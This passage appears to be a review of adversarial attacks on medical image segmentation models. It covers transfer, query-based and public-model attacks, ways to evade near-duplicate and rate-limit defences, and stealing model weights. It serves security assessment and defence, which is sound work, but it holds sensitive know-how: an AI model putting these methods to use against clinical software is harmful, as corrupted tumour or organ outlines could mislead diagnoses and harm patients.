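*LatAtk*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), adapts feature-level attacks to medical images. It uses a U-Net to outline the diseased area and perturbs only that area. The attack disrupts the features that contribute most to the surrogate's diagnosis, while a further term preserves the image's texture. Li, Huang and colleagues report better transfer than earlier methods on skin and eye images. Their targets were classifiers, so the results don't show how feature-level attacks would affect a segmentation mask.

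### Attacks without a segmentation model

*How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?* (Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) describes an attack for attackers who have no surrogate model, only the image. The attack expresses the image as a set of moments, which are numbers that describe its content from coarse to fine, and rebuilds the image without the finest ones. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, keeping the moments up to order 200 retains 201 × 201 = 40,401 of 65,536 moments, or about 62%.

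The attack lowered the IoU of a U-Net that outlines cell nuclei by up to 18%. FGSM, PGD and the Square attack lowered it by only about 3.5%, even when they degraded the image more. The comparison favors the new attack, because Maliamanis and colleagues computed the FGSM and PGD perturbations with an unrelated dataset. They also tested only one network. Still, the result shows that removing detail can do some damage without any knowledge of the model. This makes the missing control for VAFA more important, although this attack removes fine detail and VAFA did its damage mainly through broad patterns.

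Li, Zhang and colleagues' own attack replaces the surrogate with an image generator. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise from them, on images with their masks. It can estimate how to change an image x to make it more typical of images with mask y, and how to change it to make it more typical of images in general. The difference between the two is the direction in which the mask becomes a better fit for the image:

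∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The attacker moves the image in the opposite direction, making its correct mask less and less probable. The calculation needs no segmentation model, but the attacker needs images with masks to train the generator. Someone who has those could usually train a surrogate instead.

The method worked best on photographs of camouflaged animals and objects, where the network only has to separate the object from the background. With a ResNet50 surrogate, the generator lowered the correlation between a Swin Transformer's output and the correct mask from 0.76 to 0.48, while the best competing attack lowered it to 0.66. When the images contained many kinds of object, the generator did only slightly better than PGD and clearly worse than the feature-level attack, as the table shows. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty finding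 the easiest mistakes when there are many possible labels. A CT scan with 13 labelled organs might present the same difficulty.

An attacker who knows even less could add a fixed checkerboard pattern to every image. In the same tests on camouflaged objects, this lowered the correlation with the correct mask by about 0.01 or less for three of the five networks, but from 0.64 to 0.50 for VGG, the oldest architecture. When the attacker knows less, the result seems to depend more on whether the target happens to have a weakness to the attack.

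### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 of the argument for limited risk extends the heart-symbol result to other data, models and attack methods. There is good reason to believe this for an exact mask, because the attacker must change nearly all the intended labels and move neighbouring scores in opposite directions, and a surrogate is poorly suited to both tasks.

There is still little direct evidence about targeted attacks. Malik, Maliamanis, Li, Zhang and their colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on segmentation models, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the failure to draw a heart symbol. Their strongest transfer methods, VAFA and the feature-level attack, are also quite different from the PGD attack that failed. An attacker could in principle use VAFA's many table entries for a targeted attack by lowering the loss for a chosen mask instead of raising it for the correct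 one.

Premise 3 is even weaker for an attacker who only needs the predicted outline of an organ to be slightly too large. None of these studies tested that case, and VAFA or a feature-level attack would be a stronger test than PGD.

Untargeted attacks can do serious damage even when the attacker lacks the model's weights. On both abdominal datasets, VAFA lowered the Dice scores of networks of unknown architecture by more than 40 points on average, which is over half of their accuracy. The heart-symbol study's description of the damage as small therefore does not apply to these networks. However, the attacker had the target's training data, and an outsider with other data might do much less damage. The loss was also much smaller on tumour scans, for SAM-Med3D, and on BTCV at the lower cap.

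Malik and colleagues also measured the distance between the edges of the predicted and correct masks, ignoring the worst 5% of points. On BTCV, VAFA perturbations computed on the U-Net increased this distance for the other networks from around 10 to around 51. Errors that large put parts of an organ in clearly wrong places, so someone who checks the mask has a good chance of seeing them.

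## Attacks that query the deployed model

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a surrogate can still attack a model by sending it images and using its answers in place of the gradient. *STROKE* (2026), which presents one such attack, notes that each query takes time, may cost money and may count towards a limit. Designers of these attacks therefore try to use as few queries as possible.

### Replacing the gradient with answers

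The simplest method is random search. SimBA, short for "simple black-box attack", picks a pixel at random, brightens it by a fixed step and queries the model. If the score for the correct answer falls, SimBA keeps the change. If not, it darkens the pixel instead and queries again. If that doesn't help either, it restores the pixel and tries another. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, and 500 queries can test between 250 and 500 of them. The Square attack speeds up the search by changing a whole square of pixels at once.

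An attacker who sees scores can also estimate the gradient from pairs of queries. They draw a random pattern u, which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, add a small multiple σ of it to the image for one query and subtract the same amount for the other:

g ≈ average over patterns of [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ · u

For the toy network with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, changing the input along the pattern (1, −1) raises the score by 5 per unit, so the first estimate is 5 × (1, −1) = (5, −5). Changing it along (1, 1) raises the score by 1 per unit, so the second estimate is (1, 1). After four queries, the average of the two estimates is (3, −2), which is the exact gradient.

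A scan has far more pixels than the attacker has queries, so the gradient estimate is much rougher. If the attacker uses 500 queries to test 250 random patterns on an image of 65,536 pixels, a small step along the estimated gradient has only about 6% of the effect of an equally long step along the true one. Attackers can improve the estimate by treating blocks of pixels as single units or using only broad patterns, which leaves fewer unknowns to estimate.

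### Searching with only a mask

An attacker who receives only a mask, without scores, can still measure progress, because even small changes to the image are likely to change some of the mask's labels, usually near the edge of a structure. In *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) therefore compared their mask-only attack with attacks that normally use a classifier's scores.

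Their work, on everyday photographs, also shows why the search is difficult. The usual label-only attack on classifiers starts from an image the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original. This doesn't carry over to segmentation, because the mask gradually recovers as the noise shrinks.

As in white-box attacks, a change that advances the attack in one region can undo earlier progress in another. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly altered the whole image or overlapping patches, the objects in the mask mostly kept their outlines. Altering non-overlapping patches broke up the outlines much more.

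The attacker can also misjudge progress by counting every label that has changed since the previous step. If a change makes 10 correct labels wrong and 20 wrong labels correct again, the attack records 30 successes, although the mask now has 10 fewer errors. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each new mask with the model's first one. In the same example, its count falls by 10, and the search learns to avoid such changes. It also searches separately within each predicted structure, so that one easily damaged region doesn't use up all the queries.

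### Results on street scenes

Chen and colleagues' attack adds thin horizontal or vertical stripes, each brighter or darker by the full noise level. It spends the first fifth of its queries on random sets of stripes and keeps the most damaging set. It then reverses the stripes over the whole image, each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps every reversal that lowers the IoU.

The table shows the mean IoU of two networks on street scenes at a noise level of 8/255. NES estimates the gradient from queries, like the method above, and Bandits is a version that works with blocks of pixels.

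| Attack | PSPNet, 50 queries | PSPNet, 200 queries | SegFormer, 50 queries | SegFormer, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Random noise, keeping improvements | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.586 | 0.561 |
| NES | 0.483 | 0.474 | 0.580 | 0.553 |
| SimBA | 0.463 | 0.402 | 0.542 | 0.527 |
| Bandits | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.394 | 0.361 |
| Stripes | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.178 |

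Estimating the gradient pixel by pixel did no better than random noise with so few queries. The stripes did far more damage. On SegFormer, a Transformer, the stripe attack lowered the score to 0.189 after 10 queries, and another 190 queries reduced it by only 0.011. Most of the damage probably comes from the stripes themselves rather than from feedback from the model, in which case limiting queries would hardly help.

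The stripes may not work as well on CT scans as they do on street scenes. On ADE20K, a more varied collection of photographs, the same attack lowered SegFormer's mean IoU only from 0.437 to 0.289 after 50 queries. Chen and colleagues also define their attack's goal using the correct labels, which a real attacker may not have.

The attack by Song, Go and colleagues needs only the model's own masks, so the attacker doesn't need the correct mask. With 919 queries on average, it lowered PSPNet's mean IoU on street scenes from 0.793 to 0.057 by changing 3.5% of the pixels. The scores of two Transformers, SegFormer and SETR, remained higher, at 0.341 and 0.481. The attack sets each colour channel of the chosen pixels to its minimum or maximum, so the changes may be visible as specks.

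### DEAttack and the adaptive square attack

Two earlier attacks used queries against medical segmentation models. *DEAttack* (Cui, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions. In its usual form, the method needs no gradients. It makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, and keeps the new candidate if it scores better than the one it would replace.

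Dong and colleagues report that the attack saves queries by choosing sensitive regions and colours from the original image in advance. Cui and colleagues tested it on CT scans, skin photographs and ultrasound, changing about 1% of the pixels (about 655 in a 256 by 256 image). They claim better results than gradient-based attacks and conclude that medical segmentation models are especially vulnerable. The claimed advantage probably reflects differences in how the attacks alter an image, or gradient-based attacks that were not at their strongest. It doesn't show that queries are more useful than weights, because an attacker with the weights could run the same search and also use the gradient.

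The second attack, which Li and co-workers published in 2022, adapted the Square attack to X-rays. According to Dong and colleagues, it concentrates on the structure's pixels and learns to sample from a small area, so a few queries are enough to change the mask. A 2022 patent from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, *Black box attack method of medical image segmentation neural network*, describes a closely related method, probably from the same group. The method draws perturbations from a probability distribution, keeping them within a fixed noise level. It queries the model with each one and adjusts the distribution towards those that lower the structure's Dice score. It uses the image's correct mask to decide where to search, so the attacker needs an expert's outline or a good substitute.

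### The thyroid ultrasound study

Dietrich and McShannon provide the most detailed medical evidence. They trained a U-Net on ultrasound clips of 140 thyroid nodules, used another 21 for validation and attacked the middle frame of each of 31 test clips. The attacker knew nothing about the architecture or weights, and the model returned only a mask separating nodule from background. Each attack could use up to 500 queries per clip.

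The speckle attack imitates the grainy texture of ultrasound. It finds the edge of the predicted nodule, generates noise with roughly the statistics of real speckle and multiplies it into the image, most strongly near that edge. The search varies the noise's strength, its distance from the edge and the width of the affected band, and keeps the version with the lowest Dice score. Apart from the random noise pattern, it adjusts only these three numbers rather than 65,536 pixels, which helps explain how the attack could succeed with 500 queries.

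The frequency attack converts the image into wave patterns, selects a middle band that carries much of the tissue's texture and randomly shifts the waves in it. The search varies the band's limits, the sharpness of its cutoff and the strength of the shifts. For comparison, Dietrich and McShannon ran SimBA with steps of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Dice | Precision | Recall | Largest change to a pixel |
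|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |
| Speckle | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Frequency | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| SimBA | 0.75 | – | – | 0.05 |

Precision is the share of the predicted region that is nodule, and recall is the share of the nodule that the prediction covers. The speckle attack lowered both, so the masks missed more nodule tissue and included more healthy tissue. The loss in Dice ranged from 0.04 to 0.78 across clips.

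SimBA's poor result is weak evidence for Dietrich and McShannon's inference that attacks tailored to ultrasound may be much more effective than generic ones, because SimBA changed the images very little. Its perturbation, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 0.29, and the speckle attack's was about 20 times as large. If every change SimBA kept was a full step of 0.05, it altered only about 34 pixels per image. It presumably discarded most of its attempts, since changing one pixel by 0.05 rarely affects a mask. Noise in squares or stripes would have been a fairer generic comparison.

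The speckle and frequency attacks can be compared more directly because their perturbations were similar in overall size, at 5.9 and 5.0 respectively. The speckle attack did more than twice as much damage, and it concentrated its changes near the edge of the nodule.

### How far the thyroid result goes

The search compared every attempt with the radiologist's mask. Dietrich and McShannon call this an "oracle-assisted" stress test and acknowledge that a real attacker would need another goal, such as moving the mask as far as possible from the model's first prediction. The two goals are nearly the same when the model outlines a nodule well, but when it outlines one badly, moving away from its first prediction might even correct the mask. Song, Go and colleagues succeeded with their target models' own masks, which suggests that an attack can work without the radiologist's mask. However, those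 models were accurate on street scenes, while the thyroid model reached a Dice of only 0.76.

The size of the changes is a more serious limitation. A change of 0.27 is far above the 8/255 (about 0.03) that many studies allow. Most pixels changed much less, and the root mean square change was about 0.023, or 6/255. Speckle is also normal in ultrasound, so a sonographer might not notice a little more of it. However, no sonographer or radiologist judged the altered images in the study. The attack also altered only one frame of each clip, so a person watching the clip might become suspicious if the outline changed abruptly and then returned to normal.

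It is also unclear how much of the damage depended on the queries. Speckle of the same strength, applied once without a search, might have lowered the score considerably, but Dietrich and McShannon do not report that comparison. If ordinary extra speckle causes much of the damage, the model is vulnerable to poor scans as well as to attacks.

The study tested two untargeted attacks on one U-Net with images from one hospital, and ultrasound machines from other manufacturers process speckle differently. The result is still good evidence that withholding the weights, architecture and probabilities does not by itself protect a model from serious untargeted damage.

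### Filtering the image before segmentation

Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences that need no retraining. Denoising blurs the image slightly and replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Random preprocessing resizes and blurs five copies of the image and averages the model's probabilities across them. The ensemble defence described earlier also uses five copies, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

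| Defence | Dice, no attack | Dice, speckle attack | Dice, frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Denoising, the simplest of the three, recovered about 36% of the Dice score lost to speckle. None of the defences produced a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack, but they may help slightly, because with 31 images the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains as small as those it measured. With the defences, the masks covered more of the real nodule but also more healthy tissue, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the Dice score.

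These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because Dietrich and McShannon computed each perturbation on the undefended model. An attacker who queries the system with its filter running would keep whichever changes still work after filtering, without needing to know that the filter exists.

Random defences hinder this attacker more because the same image can produce a different mask each time, making it harder to tell whether a change to the image helped. The attacker can send each image several times and average the results. Averaging four results halves the random variation but requires four times as many queries, so random preprocessing may be more useful when combined with a limit on queries.

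### Attacks on medical classifiers and chatbots

The thyroid attacks need new queries for every image, so the attacker must have each scan in time to run them. An attacker can avoid this by computing a universal perturbation in advance. In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto (2021) found such perturbations using only queries, though they attacked classifiers rather than segmentation models.

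Their method resembles SimBA, but it adds a broad wave pattern instead of changing one pixel, and it keeps the change only if the classifier's total confidence across a set of images falls. Some versions of the attack changed the diagnosis in more than 70% of skin photographs. On chest X-rays, the rate stopped at about 50% because the classifiers called almost every image pneumonia, which was already correct for half of them.

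Koga and Takemoto could also choose which wrong diagnosis the model gave. Attacks aimed at the most serious diagnosis, such as melanoma or pneumonia, produced that diagnosis in roughly 60% to 95% of images. Attacks meant to make the model classify X-rays as normal worked about 95% of the time against one architecture but no better than random noise against another.

The method runs for up to 5,000 steps, each of which tests up to two changes on every image in the set. That comes to as many as 2 million queries for 200 X-rays and 10 million for 1,000 skin photographs, which would take about 23 days and nearly four months at one query per second. The attacker also needs the model's confidence scores. Budathoki and Dhakal failed to find a universal perturbation for a segmentation model even with its weights, which is another reason not to assume that the result carries over to segmentation.

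*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) tested attacks on models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers estimated gradients from the scores that a model gives to its possible next words, and limited the perturbation to broad patterns. They changed more than 40% of initially correct multiple-choice answers from two versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and a general-purpose Qwen model. They conclude that restricting access to the weights is not enough to protect a model. The result supports this for systems that expose their scores, but changing a multiple-choice answer is much easier than changing a segmentation outline, particularly if the model was barely confident in the correct answer.

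### Can an attacker query hospital software?

Dietrich and McShannon suggest two ways an attacker could query a deployed model. Anyone with an account, even one with few privileges, can query a cloud service that segments uploaded images. An image archive with a built-in AI module may allow indirect queries through routine work. Both are plausible, but they give no example of a product that would accept 500 altered copies of one scan, and they present their experiment as a stress test rather than a simulation of a real attacker.

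The number of queries matters less if a script can send them. At one per second, 500 queries take just over eight minutes. By hand, at 30 seconds each, they take more than four hours for a single image, while a 10-query attack takes five minutes. An attacker targeting a particular patient's scan must also finish between obtaining the image and the hospital's analysis of it. An attacker with their own access to the same product can prepare a universal perturbation without querying the hospital's system.

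### Limits, logs and duplicate detection

A provider's easiest precaution is to return only the mask, which withholds the scores that Koga and Takemoto's method and the attack on vision-language models need. This does not stop the speckle attack, which does not use scores. Defences against score-based attacks, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), apply when the attacker still has the scores.

Rate limits make these attacks even harder. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch a 500-query attack over five days, which is probably too long to alter a scan before its analysis. The attacker can use several accounts or start from a perturbation computed on a surrogate model. They can also use their queries to train a copy of the model and attack that instead. A limit strict enough to stop a 10-query attack would interfere with ordinary work.

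Logging lets an administrator notice an account that sends hundreds of images at odd hours, but only if somebody reviews the log, and by then the attacker may already have a working perturbation. Heavy use can also be legitimate. *Black-Box Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* uses gradient-free methods to adapt a model whose owner withholds the weights, and a customer who does this might look much like an attacker in the log.

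A more specific approach is to look for near-duplicates, because a query attack sends many slightly different versions of one image. The provider stores a short fingerprint of each image and raises an alarm when too many later images resemble it. An attacker might evade this by slightly rotating or cropping each query, mixing in unrelated scans or spreading the queries over several accounts. These tricks make the feedback less useful or the attack slower.

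Medical images make false alarms more likely because neighbouring frames in a clip can be almost identical. Stanford's thyroid collection contains 17,412 frames from 192 clips, or about 91 per clip. A system that processes whole clips would receive long runs of similar images from honest users. It would be better to compare frames across separate submissions, or to look for repeated versions of the same frame. None of these measures helps if the attacker runs the software on their own machine and controls its logs.

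### Can queries force a chosen mask?

No query attack appears to have made a medical segmentation model produce a mask chosen by the attacker. The thyroid attacks and the patented method only lower the overlap with the correct mask. Bortsova and colleagues failed to force a chosen mask without access to the model's weights, though their attacker sent no queries. They suspect the same would happen on other datasets, and they note that targeted attacks were already known to be difficult against classifiers.

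In principle, a query attacker who wants a specific mask only has to keep perturbations that raise the overlap with that mask, instead of those that lower the overlap with the correct one. But the attacks that need the fewest queries rely on just three numbers and a random noise pattern, which are enough to damage an outline but give the attacker little control over its shape. Producing a mask in the shape of a heart symbol would require separate control over many parts of the image, and each additional part increases the number of queries.

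Enlarging or shrinking the outline is an easier goal, because the attacker can measure the area of each returned mask and keep the perturbation that changes it most in the desired direction. The thyroid attacks did not aim for this and seem not to have done it by accident. The ratio of predicted to real nodule area, roughly estimated by dividing mean recall by mean precision, was 0.94 on clean images, 0.90 under the speckle attack and 0.96 under the frequency attack. Each attack could obtain up to 500 masks per clip, or 15,500 in all, and measuring the nodule in all of them would show how far the same search could have enlarged or shrunk it.

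## Whether model weights stay secret

An attacker who has a model's weights does not need to query the model. Premise 4 of the argument for limited risk is that attackers cannot get the exact weights of their target models. Whether that is true depends on what developers publish and how well companies and hospitals guard their files. An attacker who can't get the exact weights may still get something close to them, such as the public model that a company started from or a copy trained on the target model's outputs.

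### Published weights

Premise 4 is false for many research models because their weights are public. TotalSegmentator, a free tool that outlines more than 100 structures on CT scans, downloads its trained weights to the user's computer. The weights of MedSAM and SAM-Med3D, two medical models based on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), are also online. The MONAI project's "model zoo" offers trained networks for many organs and scan types. An attacker can run a white-box attack on any of these models.

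It is much harder to find out whether a commercial product cleared for clinical use contains one of these models. A manufacturer can fine-tune a public model without announcing it, or train its own from scratch on the same public data. So the fact that a model's weights are public doesn't show that hospitals rely on them for patient care.

Researchers build on public models. MedSAM is a version of SAM trained further on about 1.57 million medical images with masks, and other groups have adapted MedSAM in turn. *MedSAM-CA* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for skin lesions, CT and MRI. *Medical SAM3* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the newer SAM3 on 33 datasets covering 10 kinds of medical imaging. If companies work in a similar way, many private models will be derived from public ones.

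### Copies in hospitals and companies

Whether a manufacturer can keep its weights private depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the manufacturer's own servers, hospitals send scans and receive masks, and the weights stay with the company. If it runs inside the hospital, every installation includes a copy of the weights. Encryption on disk protects that copy only until the software loads it, unless the processor has a secure enclave.

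The weights of a segmentation model can fit on a USB stick. The four U-Nets that Wang and Xu attacked had 18 to 96 million parameters, or 72 to 384 megabytes at the usual four bytes per parameter. SAM's smallest version has 91 million parameters and its largest has 636 million, or about 2.5 gigabytes.

The number of copies matters as much to keeping weights secret as the protection of each copy. Suppose a product runs at 500 hospitals and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one leaks them within a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. These figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent as the calculation assumes. Still, a leak at any hospital exposes every other hospital that runs the same version.

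The developer's employees and the contractors who maintain its servers can copy the weights without breaking in. There is little evidence on how often this happens with medical models. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues cite a market forecast that 30% of attacks on AI systems through 2022 would use model theft, poisoned training data or adversarial examples, but the forecast doesn't separate theft from the other two.

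*StealthMark* (2026) describes a hidden watermark that developers can use to prove they own a medical segmentation model. The watermark leaves the segmentation masks unchanged, and the owner can check for it using only queries. This could help a company sue a competitor that sells its model, but an attacker who only uses a stolen copy to compute perturbations can keep it private, so the owner may have no way to query it.

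### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

A fine-tuned model usually stays close to the public model it was built from. Many developers freeze the public weights and train a small number of new ones, because this needs less memory and data than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Tian and colleagues trained only about 7 million parameters and left MedSAM's pre-trained encoder weights unchanged. MedSAM has the same design as the smallest SAM, which has 91 million parameters, so anyone who has downloaded MedSAM has more than 90% of the resulting model's weights.

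Another common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 768-by-768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. If B is 768 by 4 and A is 4 by 768, the developer trains only 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many. The correction can affect every entry of W, but only in a few coordinated ways.

The earlier toy network shows how this helps an attacker. Its score for "heart" was 3x₁ − 2x₂. Suppose this is the public model and fine-tuning changes the score to 3.2x₁ − 1.7x₂. The attacker doesn't know the new weights, but their signs haven't changed, so FGSM produces the same perturbation on the public model as it would on the private one. A network trained from scratch might have ended up with different signs.

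The small changes accumulate across a real network's many layers. As a rough illustration, if each of 12 layers preserved 95% of the gradient's original direction, 0.95¹², or 54%, would remain. An ordinary attack on the public model therefore loses some of its effect on the private one.

### An attack that uses only the public model

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, designed an attack to reduce this loss. Their attacker has the public SAM and the image to alter, but doesn't query the private model or know its task or training data.

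SAM has an image encoder, a small prompt encoder and a small decoder. The image encoder turns the image into a grid of numbers called features, and the decoder turns the features into a mask. Developers who adapt SAM typically fine-tune the image encoder and train the other two parts from scratch. The attacker therefore has no useful copy of the private decoder, so Xia and colleagues attack the image encoder's features. They call their method UMI-GRAT, short for "universal meta-initialized and gradient robust adversarial attack".

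In the first stage, the attacker prepares a single starting pattern that disturbs SAM's features on almost any image. Xia and colleagues used 20,000 everyday images and went through them seven times. For each image, they made two new versions of the current pattern, one using five ordinary attack steps and the other using the smallest addition that changed the features by more than a set amount, then averaged them to get the next pattern. The attacker does this once, before seeing any medical scan.

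The second stage adapts the pattern to a particular scan. A single FGSM step makes the scan's average features more like those of everyday images, for which the pattern was prepared. Ten more steps then change the scan so as to increase this loss:

L = ‖ Δₘ + 1/(m − 1) · Σ εᵢΔᵢ ‖

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the features of the altered and clean scans after layer i, and Δₘ is the difference after the last layer. The εᵢ are random noise, and the sum runs over all layers but the last. An ordinary feature attack would use only Δₘ. The noisy terms simulate the unknown changes that fine-tuning made to the gradient, which steers the attack towards perturbations that still work when the gradient shifts.

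The medical target was the smallest SAM, fine-tuned with LoRA to outline organs on abdominal CT slices. The noise level was 10, presumably out of 255, or about 4% of the intensity range. The table gives the target's mean Dice score under attacks computed on the public SAM.

| Attack | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 0.41 |
| The same with input diversity | 0.35 |
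| Feature-level attack (ILPD) | 0.34 |
| Shuffled and rotated image blocks (BSR) | 0.26 |
| UMI-GRAT | 0.05 |
| UMI-GRAT combined with ILPD | 0.04 |

UMI-GRAT almost completely destroyed the masks. On CT, nearly all of its advantage came from the noisy loss, which alone lowered the Dice score to 0.06, while the universal starting pattern alone lowered it only to 0.38. The attack took about a third of a second per image on one graphics card, excluding preparation.

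The first attack in the table is better evidence about fine-tuned models in general, because it is an ordinary method that makes no allowance for fine-tuning. It still halved the score. Malik and colleagues attacked CT scans from what appears to be the same public collection, using surrogates trained separately on the target's own data. Their PGD perturbations from a U-Net lowered the other networks' scores by only 1.3 points on average, compared with 41 points for the first attack in the table. The noise levels were similar (8/255 and 10/255), although the networks differed in design and Malik and colleagues attacked whole volumes. Having the public model that the target was fine-tuned from seems to help an attacker much more than having the target's training data.

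Xia and colleagues tested only one medical model, and LoRA probably kept its encoder close to SAM's. Full fine-tuning on a large medical collection might change the encoder more and weaken the attack. The researchers also adapted the attack to shadow detection and camouflaged objects. Ordinary attacks did nearly as well as UMI-GRAT on camouflaged objects, which appear in everyday photographs like those SAM was trained on. UMI-GRAT matters most when a model has been fine-tuned on images unlike SAM's training data, such as CT scans.

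An attacker may also guess wrong about which model the target was built from. When Xia and colleagues computed the attack on the largest SAM, it lowered mean IoU on everyday images to 0.02 for that model and to 0.18 and 0.25 for the two smaller versions. All three scores are low, so a wrong guess about the model's size would not protect the target.

### A chosen mask from the public ancestor

UMI-GRAT is untargeted. It pushes the features as far as it can from their original values, without aiming for a particular mask. A targeted version would be harder because the attacker can't work out which features produce which mask without the decoder, which the developer trains from scratch.

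An attacker who has never seen the private decoder might still be able to make a heart look enlarged by pushing the scan's features towards those of another patient whose heart really is enlarged. The decoder might then draw a large heart. Xia and colleagues did not try this, and it would require much finer control of the features than disrupting them does.

The nearest evidence comes from attacks on SAM itself. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, describe an earlier attack that makes SAM draw a mask of a chosen shape. They note that it becomes much weaker when the attacker computes it on one model and applies it to another. This matches the pattern in the heart-symbol experiment, although the images here were everyday photographs.

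Shen and colleagues themselves pursued the easier goal of hiding whatever lies inside a chosen rectangle. SAM outlines the object a user clicks on, and the attacker doesn't know where that click will be, so the attack works on a grid of points across the rectangle. When the attacker had the weights and used a noise level of 8/255, the IoU between the masks before and after the attack was 0.015. To help the perturbation transfer to other models, they randomly varied the strength of the image's frequencies at each step. They report that a perturbation computed on their own copy of the smallest SAM also worked against a real online service.

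An attacker can benefit from hiding an object without producing any particular outline. To keep a tumour from being measured, the attacker needs the mask to disappear over the tumour and stay normal elsewhere. If this kind of attack transferred to a medical model derived from SAM, it would weaken the argument for limited risk more than UMI-GRAT does, because a missing tumour looks less suspicious than a ruined mask.

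A newer public model may offer some protection against old attacks. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that DarkSAM, an attack designed for SAM, reduced segmentation performance by 98% on SAM but by only 22% on its successor, SAM2. They then used SAM2's public weights to design an attack that did considerably more damage to SAM2 than DarkSAM had. A developer who switches to a newer public model can therefore expect attackers to download it too. The study used ordinary video frames, so it is weak evidence of how a medical version of SAM2 would hold up.

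### Training a copy from a model's answers

If the target wasn't built from a public model, an attacker can try model stealing. They collect unlabelled scans of the kind the target segments, send them to the target and train a copy on the segmentations it returns. They can then compute exact gradients on the copy as often as they like.

Unlike in the attacks in the previous section, an attacker stealing a model sends it different, unaltered scans, so a detector that looks for many near-identical images may miss the theft. The attacker also needs only one set of queries, rather than a new set for every scan they want to attack.

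*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2024) tested model stealing on two classifiers of ultrasound images. One, RadFormer, labels images of the gallbladder as normal, benign or malignant. The other distinguishes COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs. The attacker could send 5,000 images to each classifier and received only the most likely label for each image. RadFormer's developers had already published its weights, so it served as a stand-in for a proprietary model, whose weights an attacker couldn't download.

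The attacker's gallbladder images were 15,800 frames from 64 public videos. Raj and colleagues trained a first copy of the target model on the frames they had sent to it. They then used that copy to label the remaining frames, about 10,800, without further queries to the target, and trained a final copy on both sets.

| Model | Gallbladder accuracy | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | – |
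| Copy, ResNet50, queried images only | 66% | 71% |
| Copy, ResNet50, best method | 73% | 80% |
| Copy, DeiT, queried images only | 71% | 75% |
| Copy, DeiT, with the extra images | 77% | 77% |

DeiT, a Transformer, made the most accurate copy. The percentages imply a test set of 122 images, so the extra images helped the DeiT copy get only seven more test images right. Raj and colleagues stress that this copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70% and 68%. That comparison matters to a competitor who wants a cheap product, but it does not show whether the copy would help someone attack the target.

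The COVID-19 copies were poorer, with 64% to 66% accuracy compared with the target's 90%. The final method didn't improve accuracy here, and its copy recognised only 33% of the COVID-19 images, compared with the target's 83%.

It is disputed whether 5,000 queries is a realistic number. A conference reviewer of Raj and colleagues' paper objected that 5,000 images is a lot for medical imaging, and RadFormer's dataset has only 1,255. Raj and colleagues replied that attacks on everyday image classifiers often use millions of queries, and that unlabelled medical images are much easier to collect than labelled ones. The queries would take 83 minutes at one per second, or 50 days under a limit of 100 per day. Even 50 days is practical for an attacker who needs to make the copy only once.

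They also tested three defences that alter the target's outputs. The most promising one cut the accuracy of one copy from 75% to 62% and lowered the target's own accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it slightly improved a copy made by another method. Another reviewer pointed out that such results do not justify dismissing the defences altogether. The results do suggest that a developer cannot rely on one of these defences without knowing how the attacker chooses the queries.

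*Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* has since extended model stealing to systems that write radiology reports. The most relevant work for segmentation is *Stealing 3D Medical Segmentation Models via Collaborative Dual-Model Architecture*, a manuscript that Li, Yang and colleagues submitted to ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference. The version in circulation is a review copy. One entry in its table of results repeats figures from a different table, apparently by mistake, so the numbers warrant some caution.

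Li, Yang and colleagues copied two models that outline brain tumours on MRI, UNETR and MedNeXt, using a UNETR as the copy each time. In the hardest test, the attacker had none of the target's training scans and sent the target only 200 volumes. The copy still reached a mean Dice of 0.84 with the experts' masks when the target was UNETR, and 0.83 when it was MedNeXt. Its Dice with the masks the target produced was 0.91 and 0.86, respectively.

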